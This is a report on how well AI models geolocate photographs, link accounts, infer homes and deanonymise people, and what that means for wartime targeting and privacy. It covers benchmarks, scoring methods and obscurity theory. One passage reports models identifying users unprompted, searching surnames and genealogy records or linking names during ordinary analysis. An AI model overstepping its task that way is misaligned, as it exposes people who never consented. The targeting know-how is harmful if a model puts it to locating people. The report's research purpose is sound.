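# AI help with finding named people from open sources in wartime

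## What does it take to find a person from open sources, and what does AI change?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information drawn from material anyone can lawfully see or buy, such as social media posts, photographs, maps, company websites and public registers. Journalists use it to check where a video comes from, human rights investigators use it to document war crimes, and armed forces use it to choose targets. Much of the work is reading and comparing, which AI models now do quickly and cheaply. In a war, this can reveal where leaders, soldiers, journalists and civilians are. Stalkers and attackers can use the same abilities in peacetime.

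An invented example shows how someone can be found from open sources. Irena is an engineer at the power company of a country at war. In winter she posts a photo of fresh snow taken from her kitchen window. In spring she complains on the same account that the saint's day fair has closed her street again. Her employer's website lists her as a shift supervisor at a named substation so that contractors know who to call.

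None of this information is secret. The photograph allows a visual inference, because the church dome, tram line and roof shapes fit one district of one city. The complaint allows an inference from an event, because the fair has a known date and only a few streets close for it. The staff page allows an inference from affiliation, because a shift supervisor is probably at the substation when shifts change. Together they narrow Irena's home down to a few streets and show which building she works in and when she is likely to be travelling between home and work.

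Combining facts narrows a search faster than most people expect. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population, a result cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study of large language models (the AI behind chatbots). As a rough illustration, eighty years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations. If a postcode's 10,000 residents were distributed among them at random, about 84% would share their combination with nobody. Movements are even more distinctive. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone records. Someone still has to match the unique record to a name, but a staff page or an old profile is often enough to do so.

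### Five tasks, and where "find" and "fix" come in

"Locating someone" can mean at least five things, which need different data and go wrong in different ways.

| Task | The question about Irena | Military stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person | Which of the company's engineers runs this account? | Find |
| Geolocating a photograph | Where was the camera when she took the picture? | Fix, for one past moment |
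| Finding a home | Where does she live? | Fix, for a place she returns to |
| Tracking movement | Where is she now, and where is she heading? | Track, which comes after fix |
| Predicting | Where will she be on Thursday morning? | No stage of its own |

The vocabulary comes from targeting. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its own AI models and some of its rivals' models, describes finding as identifying a target and working out who it is and why it matters. Fixing means locating the target at a particular place and time. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual of targeting doctrine, lists four steps after these: track, target, engage and assess. Tracking starts once there is a definite fix, and if observers lose the target, they will probably have to fix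 it again. Prediction most closely matches planners' estimate, made during the fix, of how long the target will stay vulnerable.

Some of the tasks match the stages only loosely. Under the manual, the find step detects a possible target, and positive identification comes only during the fix, along with a location accurate enough for an attack. Anthropic requires less precision for a fix, only enough to collect further intelligence or disrupt what the target is doing. So a guess that puts Irena in the right district might count as a fix for someone who wants to send a watcher there, but it would be useless for aiming a missile. On most of its test photographs, Anthropic's best model missed by more than a district, and the company acknowledges that its tests do not closely resemble locating someone in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield.

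Confusing the tasks can make a person seem safer or more at risk than they are. A geolocated photograph shows where the camera was, perhaps months ago, and Irena may have taken hers at her sister's flat. In a test on old geotagged tweets, Anthropic defined "home" as the centre of the small cluster of points from which a user sent the most messages, which for some people would be an office. Tracking someone requires a steady supply of recent positions, which public posts rarely provide. Predicting where someone will be can work with older information, such as last year's shift pattern, if their habits haven't changed.

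### Cost as a form of protection

Three kinds of AI system matter here. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on AI geolocation, warns that such models can infer where someone took a photograph even when the file no longer contains GPS data. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search. Lermen and colleagues built one that received a description of an unnamed person, searched the web, compared sources and either proposed a name or abstained. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run where the developer cannot monitor its use.

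These systems change how much work it takes to collect facts about Irena that already exist. The difficulty of collecting such facts has long given people a kind of privacy, which lawyers call practical obscurity. The phrase goes back to a 1989 US Supreme Court case in which journalists wanted the FBI's criminal record sheet on a man named Medico. His arrests, charges and convictions might all have appeared in public court files, but those files were in different courthouses and would have been very hard to locate and compile, according to Salem Press's account of the case. The court held that the government could withhold the sheet. It found a strong privacy interest in "compiled computerized information", whatever the status of each entry, according to the US Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, which quotes the ruling.

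Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) applied the idea of obscurity to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity*. By their definition, online information is obscure if it lacks one or more of four things: visibility to search, unprotected access, identification of the person concerned, and clarity about what it means. AI seems to weaken the protection that three of these gaps provide. An agent can read pages that a search engine ranks poorly, a model that links accounts supplies the missing identity, and a vision-language model can extract a location from a picture with no caption. Access controls are the exception, because a working password or a private account keeps out a model that has no login, just as it keeps out a person.

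Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued in a 2013 essay on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the effort of finding obscure information deters less committed searchers but doesn't stop competent and determined ones. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to war and espionage. It argues that much of what protects people from intelligence targeting is the cost of analysis, more than secrecy. The data is free online, cheap to buy, or probably already held by a hostile intelligence service, and the expensive part has been paying analysts to search and correlate it.

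Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their agent tried to identify, a job they think could take a human investigator hours. At that rate, trying to identify 1,000 people would cost at most $4,000, while one investigator spending three hours on each would need about a year and a half of full-time work. These costs are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and most of the tests used people who had openly linked their accounts, which made them easier to identify than most. In Anthropic's account-linking test, the median case file was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours to read. One of Anthropic's models finished a full assessment in about 11 minutes.

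It is less clear whether AI only makes searches cheaper or also finds people whom human investigators could not. Lermen and colleagues think cost is the only change for pseudonymous accounts, where the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also have recognised. Anthropic believes that its best models are approaching superhuman ability at working out where outdoor photographs were taken. If so, AI would expose some people whom no amount of human labour could have found.

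Anthropic predicts two effects. Individuals and small groups would gain an ability they never had because they could not hire or train analysts. Large, well-funded services would start to make full use of data they already hold but lack the staff to exploit. Both are forecasts, and Anthropic says it did not directly measure uplift, meaning how much more a user achieves with a model than with the other means available. Anthropic's companion report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does describe people who tried to use its models to build systems for monitoring dissidents.

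Some outside evidence supports the prediction about large services. In 2022 a panel of advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, examined the personal data that those agencies buy. The privacy group EPIC, whose records request made the panel's report public, summarised the findings in *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). By EPIC's account, the agencies were collecting more and more data, including location data, without knowing how much they had or what they were doing with it. These findings are consistent with agencies holding data they don't use, but they could equally reflect poor record-keeping, which a language model would not fix.

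If the cost argument is right, AI probably increases the risk most for people like Irena, a shift supervisor. She was safe because nobody would have worked for a week to find her, but at a few dollars per person, somebody might search for everyone on the staff list. The risk to presidents and generals probably changes less, because a hostile state would always have paid a team of analysts to look for them.

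### Open, bought, hacked and intercepted data

Anthropic's prediction about large intelligence services covers more than OSINT, because their archives may contain stolen or intercepted material. Accounts of wartime targeting often fail to distinguish such material from open-source information. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* (2020), a set of standards for online investigations from the UN human rights office, defines open-source information as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes information on sites that require every visitor to register, but not databases sold only to police or licensed investigators, or anything an investigator learns by messaging someone.

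Data that an army buys therefore counts as open-source if the general public can buy it too. The advisers to ODNI used the same test, treating commercially available information as a subset of public information and excluding data that vendors sell only to governments. Much of this commercial data comes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and it can include the movements of individual phones. Sellers may remove the names, but the advisers warned that a buyer can often restore them using other purchased data.

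Stolen data is harder to classify as open or closed. Freeman (2021), in *Hacked and Leaked*, distinguishes hacked information, which an outsider takes without authorised access, from leaked information, which an insider may lawfully see but shares without permission. Either kind meets the definition of open source once it is on the open web. If hackers copy the power company's payroll, the file stays closed until someone posts it on a forum. Irena's address is then technically open source, although OHCHR notes that legal and ethical limits on using such material may remain.

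Interception means capturing a call, a message or a radio signal on its way. It depends on access that the public does not have, so the captured material is a closed source unless someone publishes it. A strike that follows an intercepted phone call is therefore not evidence that public posts would have been enough to find the victim. A model can also sort through an intercepted archive as readily as a public feed, so the fact that AI helped locate someone does not necessarily mean it did so from open sources.

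### When public information is still private

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy can be breached even if every fact was in plain view. In her account, each social setting has norms about what information is appropriate to share there and where it may travel next, and privacy survives when information flows by those norms. Her argument does not depend on how much effort a search takes, so it offers a reply to a sceptic who says that practical obscurity was only ever a by-product of paper filing, and that Irena has no complaint if somebody looks closely at a photograph she published.

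Nissenbaum's later lecture slides, *Contextual Integrity*, divide a flow of information into five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. In Irena's complaint about the fair, she is both subject and sender, her neighbours are the recipients, the information is that her street has closed, and the terms are those of ordinary gossip. If an enemy officer copies her post into a file on power company staff, the information and its subject stay the same, but the sender, recipient and terms change. On Nissenbaum's account, those changes are enough to make the flow a violation.

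The theory doesn't easily account for flows of information that depart from the norms of their setting but that many people would still defend. For example, a soldier who posts a picture for friends does not expect it to reach a war crimes investigator. OHCHR deals with this by telling investigators to weigh a person's reasonable expectation of privacy in different digital spaces, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

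Some researchers have tried to build a similar judgement into the models. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) want a model to give a location only as precisely as the scene in the picture warrants, so that a famous landmark could get an exact answer and a private home a vague one. They found that they could recover the right level of detail from a model's internal activity before it answered, even when the answer then disclosed too much or too little, and they used that signal to adjust the output. This accounts only for context visible in the image, so a model that gets only Irena's snow picture cannot tell whether its answer will go to her cousin or the enemy officer.

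## How accurately can a model tell where a photograph was taken?

The best AI models now place about a quarter of ordinary outdoor photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, and about half within 40 km. Whether that endangers anyone depends on what the searcher already knows. An enemy officer who has read Irena's staff page knows which city she works in, so a model that names the right region adds nothing, but one that names the right street could lead someone to her door. In most published tests, the model has to search the whole world, and the most popular scoring method gives almost the same score for finding the right town as for finding the right street.

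### What a model draws on

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a Google Street View scene and guess where it is. For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) had three expert players, including the 2025 world champion, write out the evidence behind their guesses for 500 scenes. Infrastructure such as utility poles and roadside posts came up most often, 941 times in 800 explanations, followed by vegetation (797) and architecture (404). Language, which usually meant writing on signs, came up only 218 times.

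Models appear to use similar clues. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) presents a specialised geolocation model and maps which parts of a picture influenced its predictions. These included plants, road markings, utility posts and signs, although no one had trained the model to use them.

Towns contain more of these clues than the countryside. Half of PIGEON's guesses were within 44 km of the true location overall, and half were within 10 km in the most densely populated fifth of its test locations. Its predictions were least certain for tunnels, forests, open water, dark scenes and indoor spaces. If newer models share this pattern, they would locate a civilian's photograph of the view from a city flat more accurately than a soldier's photograph taken in a wood.

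Models also recognise particular places, and partial knowledge can mislead them. Anthropic describes how three of its models tried to locate a photograph of a pub in Cape Town. Mythos 5 combined clues in the picture with its knowledge of the world and named the right city. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fixed on a more famous pub in New Zealand called the Stags Head. Sonnet 5 settled on Wellington, while Opus 5 went back and forth before choosing Melbourne, about 10,000 km from Cape Town. Anthropic thinks its Mythos models do better mainly because they know more about the world and have better vision.

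A model's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues found that models tended to jump to a conclusion and then list clues to fit it, including some that were not in the picture. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a roadside post as a standard German design and concluded that the scene was in Germany, but it was in Czechia. Some models cited Google Maps or Google Earth even though they had no tools. Anyone checking an answer therefore has to look for each clue in the picture.

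### How search changes the task

A model with web search can guess a location, look for a document or picture that would confirm it, and revise the guess if nothing turns up, so it doesn't have to remember the place. For example, *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), used ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, with the coordinates removed. Given a seaside picture from Chile, ChatGPT identified a pier and then found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses at a particular bay. Gemini focused on the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, wet winds cross mountains.

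The fact-checkers concluded that search works best when a picture contains something man-made and distinctive. They warned that when the first guess is wrong, search tends to accumulate material that supports the wrong place.

A larger experiment also found that web search helped some models and hurt others. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models look around Street View scenes, and gave 13 of them web search in a separate run. Search improved the scores of seven models on 42 locations from GeoGuessr championship finals, but of only four models on 80 locations the researchers picked. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on every championship location after using up its permitted steps on searches. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study, search raised the average score on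 one set of locations and lowered it on the other, each by less than 200 points out of 5,000.

Those results probably understate what search can do with a personal photograph. The researchers excluded scenes that opened on a famous landmark when they chose their 80 locations, and many Street View scenes show little besides a road. A holiday picture that shows a café's name contains much more to search for.

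### Anthropic's test of 6,000 photographs

Anthropic's test in September 2026 gave the models no metadata, search or other tools, so it measured only what they could see and what they already knew. The company drew 6,000 pictures from a public collection on the photo-sharing site Flickr, all with precise location tags, which it hid from the models. It removed pictures that nobody could place, such as drawings and extreme close-ups, and balanced the sample across continents.

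| Model | Median distance error | Within 1 km | Photographs within 1 km (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 1,420 |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 1,390 |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 1,080 |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 590 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 1,000 |

The two measures suit different purposes. A circle with a radius of 37 km covers about 4,300 square kilometres, more than two and a half times the area of Greater London. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometres, nearly 1,400 times less. Even the smaller circle does not identify an address, since it would contain about 16,000 people in a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre.

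Mythos Preview placed about 1,420 photographs within 1 km of their true location and roughly another 1,580 between 1 km and 37 km away. The remaining 3,000 guesses missed by more than 37 km, but the median error doesn't show how much more.

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but K3 placed about 1.7 times as many photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken. For someone trying to stay hidden, the number of near-exact answers matters more than the median error. K3's result is especially important because it is an open-weight model.

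The models probably did not rely mainly on remembering individual images, although the Flickr collection has been public for years. Anthropic checked this with a separate set of pictures from after the models' training data ended, and the results had a similar distribution.

They could still have benefited from seeing other people's pictures of the same places. In four older Flickr-based test sets, Haas and colleagues found that between 58% and 77% of the test locations were within 100 metres of a photograph in their model's training data. A view from Irena's kitchen window has far fewer near-duplicates online than a view of a cathedral square, so Anthropic's figures may overstate how well a model would locate her photograph.

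### Are the models better than people?

Anthropic bases its claim that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on a comparison with GeoGuessr players. The Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players, had a median error of 151 km, compared with 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. By this measure, both Mythos models easily beat the Champion Division, and Opus 5 is about level with the Master Division.

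The players' figures come from a different test, though. Haas and colleagues ran 458 online matches between PIGEON and human opponents, and no player saw Anthropic's photographs. Players could also turn around and move through the scene, whereas Anthropic's models got one still picture. Extra views help a great deal. A simplified version of PIGEON had a median error of 131 km with one image and 61 km with a four-image panorama.

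Other differences made the game harder. Rounds became more difficult as a match went on, and a player could have as little as 15 seconds left to guess after the opponent did. Street View scenes also contain different clues from those in personal photographs. About 8% of the clue labels in the GeoRC experts' explanations concerned Street View itself, such as the camera car or the image quality, and that knowledge doesn't help locate a picture taken on someone's phone.

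Results can vary greatly with the type of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that are now out of date. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km of the true location, but no model placed more than 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km. Roughly 85% of the social media-style pictures contained text, which probably explains much of the gap. Because the gap is so large, it isn't safe to compare a model's median on Flickr pictures with a person's median on street views.

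Tests that give people and models the same scenes are more informative, and in two recent ones the top players beat the models. On the championship locations in Mao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to a miss of about 207 km, while the human experts averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. In GeoRC, the three expert players named the right country in 90% to 97% of scenes, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 91%.

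Neither comparison is perfectly fair. For the championship rounds, Mao and colleagues counted only the better of two finalists' guesses, which favors the humans. The finalists had a minute per round and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and had to state coordinates from memory. Opus 4.8's score rose to 4,646 points when the researchers stopped it from moving around, which suggests that some of its shortfall came from managing the controls rather than reading the scene. Neither study included a Mythos model.

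In 2023, PIGEON beat one of the world's best professional players in all six games they played, though Talreja and colleagues still think that human experts hold a small lead. Since then, general-purpose chatbots that anyone can use have come close to a level that once required a specialised system, which its makers withheld from the public.

On this evidence, the best models are better than nearly everyone at guessing the region of an unfamiliar scene, and roughly as good as champion GeoGuessr players. This is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because a hostile intelligence service would assign an analyst with satellite images and an afternoon to work, rather than a GeoGuessr player with a minute to guess. These comparisons don't show how a model would fare against that analyst.

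### How scoring hides the last few kilometres

GeoGuessr turns distance into points, and several AI tests have borrowed its formula. Haas and colleagues worked it out by recording results from the game. For the world map, it is approximately

score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

where d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true place. The points fall quickly over hundreds of kilometres and hardly at all over the first few.

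| Miss | Points | Area of a circle with that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 0.8 km² |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 79 km² |
| 200 km | 4,373 | about 126,000 km² |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 | about 12.5 million km² |

A model that reduces its error from 2,000 km to 200 km gains more than 3,000 points. Reducing it from 5 km to 500 metres adds only 15 points, although it shrinks the area to search by a factor of 100. For an attacker who already knows the town, almost all the value comes from the second improvement.

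Average scores can rank models badly. In an invented example, model A misses each of ten photographs by 20 km, while model B places nine within 50 metres and misses the tenth by 10,000 km. Model A averages about 4,930 points and model B about 4,500, so A ranks higher even though B found the right street nine times and A never did.

The test by The Paper (澎湃新闻) had a similar result. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the ten photographs within a kilometre, but a commercial geolocation service and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, took the top two places on points. They were less precise on most pictures but more consistent across all ten. The Paper acknowledged that the scoring formula gives little weight to short distances, and warned that chance can strongly affect results from ten photographs and a single run.

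The flattening comes from the size of the map. Mao and colleagues give the constant as one tenth of the map's diagonal, and the world map's diagonal is about 14,917 km. On a city map with a diagonal of 30 km, a 5 km miss would earn only about 940 points and a 500-metre miss about 4,230. A test confined to one city would therefore show much larger differences between models and be closer to what someone looking for Irena needs.

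Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using open sources, dealt with the problem by adding a second measure. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes a Mean Log Score that runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the logarithm of the distance. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. Under the GeoGuessr formula, the first improvement is worth 15 points and the second about 1,260.

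A log score would rank model B above model A, because the geometric mean of B's errors (the average that a logarithmic scale implies) is about 170 metres, against 20 km for A. But a log score can reward precision that nobody needs. A journalist who only wants to know whether a video comes from Sudan or Chad gains nothing from a model that is accurate to 50 metres. Reporting the share of guesses within each distance band avoids having to choose between scoring methods, and Bellingcat also published those figures.

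### Photographs that nobody had published

Bellingcat's October 2026 test used 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet, so they could not have been in any model's training data or turned up in a reverse image search. Bellingcat asked for one set of coordinates per photograph. It compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral with the open-weight Kimi and two dedicated geolocation systems.

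Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within a kilometre, and the leaders placed more than half within 25 km. Ten out of 52 is about 19%, close to Opus 5's result on Flickr pictures, but with so few photographs the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. The test is therefore better evidence that models can place private pictures than of which model does it best.

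The models rarely failed to answer. The commercial service GeoSeer declined four photographs and Mistral's model declined one, because the photographs were poor evidence, not because of privacy. But in the 2025 tests by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable answer 61% of the time, largely because it refused.

Bellingcat's two earlier rounds show how quickly the field has moved. The June 2025 round tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs, according to *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a post on The Map Room, a blog about maps. A few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search, and all the other models did worse than Lens. In August, Google's AI Mode did best, according to a reprint by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. It beat every GPT model, including June's winner, o4-mini-high, and was the only system to recognise the Dutch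 seaside town of Noordwijk in one of the pictures.

Results from these rounds are not directly comparable, because Bellingcat used harder photographs in 2026 and became stricter about what counted as an answer. It still reported a marked improvement. In June 2025 it tested whether a chatbot could beat a reverse image search, but by October 2026 it was using pictures that had no original for a reverse image search to find.

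### What a wrong location means in use

Postma and Ramalho conclude that trustworthy geolocation still requires people. The leading models were very good at finding the general area, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time. A mistake could kill someone in military use, and would damage Bellingcat's reputation for accuracy.

If someone gave Mythos Preview 1,000 pictures like those in Anthropic's test, about 240 of its answers would be within a kilometre of the true location, but the coordinates alone would not show which ones. Anyone who acted on the whole list without checking it would mostly go to places unconnected to the people they were looking for.

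People can't reliably predict which photographs a model will locate correctly either. Before their test, The Paper's fact-checkers ranked ten photographs by how hard they expected each to be. They rated a Los Angeles street beside a public building, with a bus stop sign and a landmark in view, as the easiest. It came seventh on the six systems' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. A picture from Spain that they had rated as moderately hard got nearly full marks, with every system within a kilometre. People deciding which of their own photographs are safe to post probably make the same kind of mistake.

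To check a model's answer, a person compares the photograph with maps, satellite images or street views of the suggested place. In April 2025 Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, compared the arrival of these models to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Higgins thought the models made the same job faster, but that a person still had to check the result.

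That remaining work protects potential victims less than it might seem to, because attackers can check a model's answers too. Comparing a photograph with one neighbourhood takes far less time than searching a country. A model that gets close on only a quarter of photographs still saves attackers most of the work on that quarter, and a failed attempt wastes little of their time.

Knowing the right district may be enough to send someone to watch for a person, but a stalker needs the building, and may find it by combining a rough location with a name on a public register. None of these tests measured whether a model can place a photograph to within metres, as a strike would require.

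A guess that is slightly wrong may be more dangerous than one that is far off. Anyone who knows which country Irena lives in would immediately discard a guess in New Zealand, so it would do her no harm. But a guess two streets from her flat would fit everything else in the file, so someone might act on it and endanger her neighbours.

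## How well can a model link accounts and infer where someone lives?

Given a week of someone's posts, the best AI models get within about 20 km of that person's home half the time, but rarely within a kilometre. They are better at putting names to accounts. In the most favourable tests, they correctly named half to two-thirds of the people behind disguised profiles, though these people had already published a lot about themselves. In the same tests, the models also named people who had nothing to do with the accounts.

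Irena's safety depends on how well a model can link accounts and infer where she lives. Suppose she posted her snow picture and her complaint about the fair from an account without her surname. Until someone connects that account to the staff page, an enemy officer knows roughly where an unnamed woman lives and where a named engineer works, but not that they are the same person.

### How to score account linkage

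Account linkage means working out that two or more accounts belong to the same person. Suppose the officer has a pile of posts from several platforms, and ten pairs of accounts in it really do belong together. Precision is the share of a model's proposed links that are correct. Recall is the share of the true links that it finds. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

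Three invented models show how it behaves.

| Model | Links proposed | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so model B scores low even though it found every true link, because it also made 30 false ones. But F1 treats a missed link and a false link as equally bad, so model A ranks above model C even though A made two false links and C made none. Someone at risk of being mistaken for Irena would much prefer that the officer used model C.

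### Simulated protest movements

Anthropic used F1 to score its own linkage test. The company had AI models write posts by invented people on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook, set in protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. This gave 200 tasks: 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. Difficulty depended on factors such as the number of accounts and how little evidence connected them. The tested models also had to sort people into targets with useful information, close associates of those targets, and bystanders.

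Mythos Preview linked accounts best, coming closest to the highest achievable score at every level of difficulty. It took about 11 minutes to go through a file that a person would need two and a half hours to read. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones, where the invented people were more careful to keep their accounts apart. Mythos Preview was also the best at sorting people and Sonnet 5 was the worst, while K3, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were level in between.

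If the same is true of real accounts, being careful still gives some protection against a model that anyone can download. People who take no care are about as exposed to that model as to the best one.

Anthropic found repetitive, artificial phrasing in the posts, and treats the results as a guide to how models compare rather than to how well they would do on real people. The results could overstate or understate that performance. A generated character may repeat telling details more consistently than a real person would, which makes linking easier, but real people also reuse usernames and profile pictures, which can help a model link their accounts.

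### Finding a home from a week of tweets

Anthropic tested how well models can locate people from text using posts from GeoText, a public collection of geotagged tweets from 2010 with codes in place of usernames. It hid the location tags and kept 1,697 users who had an identifiable home, defined as the place a user tweeted from most. It gave each model one week of a user's posts and a restricted search tool.

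| Model | Median distance error | Share of users it ran searches for |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | over 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | over 99% |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 26.4 km | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 31.0 km | 87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | over 99% |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km | none |

So many of the users lived in or near New York that a model might have scored well by naming the biggest city every time. The last row shows the result of that strategy, which misses by a median of 727 km, so the models must have been drawing on what people wrote.

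A circle with a radius of 20 km still covers about 1,260 square kilometres, or four-fifths of Greater London. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, 8% of the total, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic looked at how:

- 95 of them (70%) had given themselves away by naming places such as a dormitory, a venue, a street or a postcode.
- 17 (13%) had named nothing so specific, but their dialect, slang, local radio and TV, transit lines and sports teams were enough.
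- 23 (17%) were probably luck. The model worked out the metropolitan area and guessed its centre, and the user happened to live nearby.

Without the lucky guesses, the figure falls to 112 users, or 6.6%. Most of those users could have protected themselves by leaving out place names. The 17 could not easily have protected themselves, because few people notice which of their words are local.

The tweets had been public for 16 years, so a model might have memorised them. To check, Anthropic gave the models only the codes of 185 other users, and none of their posts. The models' median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, compared with 677 km for the New York guess on the same users. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised a list of users and homes, but weaker evidence that they didn't recognise the tweets, since the check didn't include any. Anthropic also blocked any search that contained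 a user's code or a run of words copied from a post.

### Looking for a name in order to find a place

Anthropic had asked the models only for locations, but its staff found in the transcripts that they regularly tried to identify the users. One user had posted a tribute to a grandmother that included her surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each searched for the surname or for genealogical records. This led them to the family's metropolitan area, but their final answers were 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Relatives often live apart, so a surname can lead to the wrong household.

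Other researchers have seen models identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised record and a second source that contained the same person's name. Claude 4.5 linked the two in 16 of 20 cases even when the task was ordinary analysis. A system that detects only requests to identify someone would miss these cases.

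Anthropic suspects that its privacy rules lowered the scores. It restricted what the models could search for, discouraged them from identifying users, and did not let them build up a file over several rounds. Without those limits, it expects that models would locate people more accurately and that the best might outperform the rest by a wider margin. It has not tested this and is wary of doing so. The scores may also have been close together because a week of tweets often doesn't contain enough information to find a home, however good the model is.

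Evidence from a related task gives the company's explanation some support. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often models could name the person behind an anonymised interview. Kimi K3 confidently and correctly named about 12% of people from memory alone and 39% when it could search the web.

### Putting names to pseudonymous accounts

In 2025, agents could already infer a good deal about the people behind pseudonymous accounts. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a system that did this with 85–92% accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues. The paper's authors searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether the details led to a real person, a step that the 2026 studies automated.

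Lermen and colleagues ran the most informative of these studies. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of what was left. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. At the same rates, a search for 1,000 people would produce about 670 correct names and 74 wrong ones.

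A second test ran in the opposite direction, from a known person to a hidden account. The system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, designed for matching film ratings, found 0.1%.

People who post little are much harder to match. In a test using Reddit film discussions, Lermen and colleagues split each user's posts into two sets and tried to match the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

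Success also depends on the type of user. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports an attack that tries to match anonymous chatbot conversations to the people who wrote them. It identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a collection of coding chats, but for only about 10% in a more general collection. These results used a setting that accepted one in ten false matches, which is far too many for anyone who needs to be sure.

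The recall figures for Hacker News may be too high, because those users had linked their accounts openly. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to be a better guide to real use. But precision also depends on what share of the people searched for have an account to find, and everyone in both Hacker News tests had one.

The share of matches that are correct depends heavily on how many of the people being searched have accounts. In an invented example, the enemy officer wants to know which of 10,000 utility workers have accounts on a dissident forum, and only 100 do. His system finds half of the real accounts and gives a wrong match for 1% of people, whether or not they have an account. It returns 50 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the people on his list are uninvolved. If all 10,000 had accounts, 98% of the system's matches would be correct.

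The officer could reduce the errors by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could still find about 9% of the real matches this way at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. But the right threshold depends on how rare the accounts are, which the officer usually doesn't know.

### How far to trust a confident answer

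In the most recent check on these results, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit, and tested 15 model configurations on them. The best five, two of them open-weight, named the right person 47–48% of the time. Three open-weight models could name 15–28% of the people without search, from what they had learned in training.

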